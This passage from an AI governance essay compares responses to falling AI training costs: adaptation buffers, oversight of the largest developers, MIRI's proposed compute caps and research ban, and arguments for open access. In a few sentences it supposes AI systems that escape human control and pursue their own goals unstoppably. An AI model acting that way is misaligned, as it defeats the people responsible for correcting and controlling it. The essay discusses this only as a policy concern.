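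In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner distinguishes two kinds of target. A government that wants to know how close developers are to AGI has a frontier target and can concentrate on the few largest training runs. A government that wants to stop a novice from attacking the power grid has a fixed-capability target and must watch more people every year. Training-compute thresholds work reasonably well for frontier targets if regulators keep raising them, but they work badly for fixed-capability targets.

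### Oversight of the largest developers

Pilz and colleagues argue that governments should watch the biggest spenders most closely, because dangerous abilities will probably appear first in their models. Governments could require these companies to test for such abilities, share what they find and assess the risks before training. Cloud companies could verify who their customers are, look for suspicious activity and shut down a model that is causing harm. Monitoring large clusters would also help, because the number of chips limits how many copies of a model anyone can run.

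This kind of oversight can stay manageable as costs fall if its compute threshold rises with the largest training run. In Epoch AI's median scenario, only 11 notable models released in 2030 use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. The count is three in the conservative scenario and 56 in the aggressive one. Regulators could examine 11 models a year in far more depth than they could several hundred.

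Pilz and colleagues claim only that focusing on large training runs would address the most severe risks "at least for a time". Some dangerous abilities may never need a large run. They note that the protein model AlphaFold took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, and that similar specialised tools could help people develop biological weapons. A company that discovers its model is uncontrollable can refuse to release it, but can't stop the cost of building another from falling. An agreement among leading companies to pause has the same weakness, since it works only while few others can afford to continue.

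### Using the lead time for defence

Governments can prepare for a dangerous ability in the period between its first appearance and its spread. Toner calls this period an "adaptation buffer" and thinks using it well is more realistic than trying to keep the ability out of reach forever. She compares trying to block access forever to controlling nuclear weapons in a world where building them took less uranium each year. Inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

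During the buffer, governments could help power and water companies strengthen their computer systems, and could pay for defensive software built on the best available models. They could also guard against biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. Toner presents these as examples, not expert recommendations. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) likewise proposes adaptation to complement restrictions on what models can do.

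The buffer is shorter than the projection suggests for anyone who can use a model someone else trained. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by roughly three to eight months, and a criminal can download one as soon as its developer releases it. For misuse, the buffer therefore lasts only until the first developer with enough money publishes the weights, and the projection is useful mainly for estimating how many developers could do so.

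Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Companies can test early whether their models help novices to make weapons, which gives everyone more warning. They can also delay the open release of new abilities by months or years. Pilz and colleagues favour giving only trusted researchers access to the weights of advanced models, because a published model can't be recalled.

Leaders can also use their better models to defend against weaker ones, for example by finding and fixing software flaws before attackers do. This works less well where attack is much easier than defence. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a protein model that can't find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker model. Toner concedes that several new threats could arrive at once, or that hospitals and utilities could take too long to adapt. She is much less hopeful that adaptation would work against AI systems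 that escape human control.

### Limits on compute and research

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) think waiting to adapt is too dangerous. Their proposal from MIRI's governance team, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, aims to prevent anyone from building AI far more capable than people at every mental task until researchers know how to make it safe, which could take decades. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. People could keep using existing models, but further training of them could use no more than 10^23 FLOP.

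To enforce the limits, the coalition would locate AI chips and allow groups of more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, only in monitored facilities. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would take 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, which assumes they run at their full 16-bit speed. At the 25% utilisation in the worked example, they would take eight years.

Limits on compute would not hold for long if algorithms kept improving. If the compute needed for an ability fell threefold a year, the coalition would have to keep reducing the number of chips it allows outside monitored facilities. After about two and a half years, a single H100 could do what 16 could do at the start. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so ordinary computers could do the same one to two years later. Scher and colleagues don't want governments to monitor people's home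 computers, and doubt that governments could.

They therefore propose to ban research that leads towards superintelligence, while admitting that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Besides steady progress, they worry that a single invention could, with little warning, save as much compute as two years of ordinary progress, and that an entirely different approach to AI might need far less compute than deep learning. They think a ban is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. Governments would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

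Forethought gives a reason to think that a limit on compute could hold longer without a research ban. If most software savings appear only in large training runs, capping the size of runs also prevents most of those savings. But the GPT-2 reproductions suggest that software has cut the compute needed even for small runs by about 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, one H100 would match the original 16 after about four years instead of two and a half. How much Forethought's argument weakens the case for a research ban therefore depends on how long the coalition needs the limits to last.

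Scale dependence is also a problem for the opposite policy, in which governments allow larger training runs but try to slow research, because more compute makes good methods easier to spot. For example, Forethought says that if transformers had not yet been invented, even a badly made one would now beat the older design so clearly that researchers could hardly miss it.

Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would have major drawbacks. It would give up useful abilities, hurt AI companies and their investors, end the American lead and give governments powers that they could abuse. They consider these drawbacks less serious than the risk of extinction, or of a few people controlling a superintelligence. They also acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will. A partial agreement would cause only a limited delay, since they expect a Chinese company to catch up within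 about six months if only the United States stopped. If China stopped too, the next country might take a couple of years to catch up.

### The case for wide access

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue against relying on restrictions. Nuclear controls work partly because enriched uranium is hard to obtain, but the main techniques for building AI are widely known and capable models can be downloaded. To keep dangerous abilities from spreading, governments would have to license models, restrict open weights and perhaps limit where researchers can work, and these controls would have to become stricter as costs fell.

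Kapoor and Narayanan also point to the history of computer security. The US government once restricted the export of encryption software because criminals could use it, but encryption later became the basis of online banking and shopping. Programs that search for software flaws much faster than any person have been free for years, and defenders now use them as standard tools. Wide access can therefore strengthen defence as well as attack, particularly when defenders have better access to the systems they are testing.

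They prefer to make society more resilient, in much the same ways as Toner. Such measures help whether an attacker used a large model, a small one or none, and they don't depend on the price of training, whereas "a single technical breakthrough that makes models cheaper to train" could defeat a policy of restricting access. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace*, discussing weapons of mass destruction, argues that when people can run a capable model on their own hardware, nobody can watch how they use it or enforce its safeguards, so methods copied from nuclear inspections are no longer enough.

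The computer-security precedents are less reassuring than they appear. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that early internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage before defences improved, that many schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly protected, and that the US government has done little to build resilience. They also accept that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run, and that testing before release could give defenders more time. In practice, this puts them close to Toner, who supports short delays but not permanent restrictions.

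Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks will always be cheaper to carry out than to defend against, and that attackers may have better tools for a while even where defence eventually wins. This objection is strongest for biological weapons, because a vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute than a software fix. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, all of which governments can control without restricting AI.

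Their argument is about people misusing AI. It does not show that society could adapt to a system that pursues its own goals and can't be stopped, the danger Scher and colleagues mainly want to prevent. A single such system may be enough to cause that harm, so the cost of building the first one matters at least as much as how quickly later ones become cheap.
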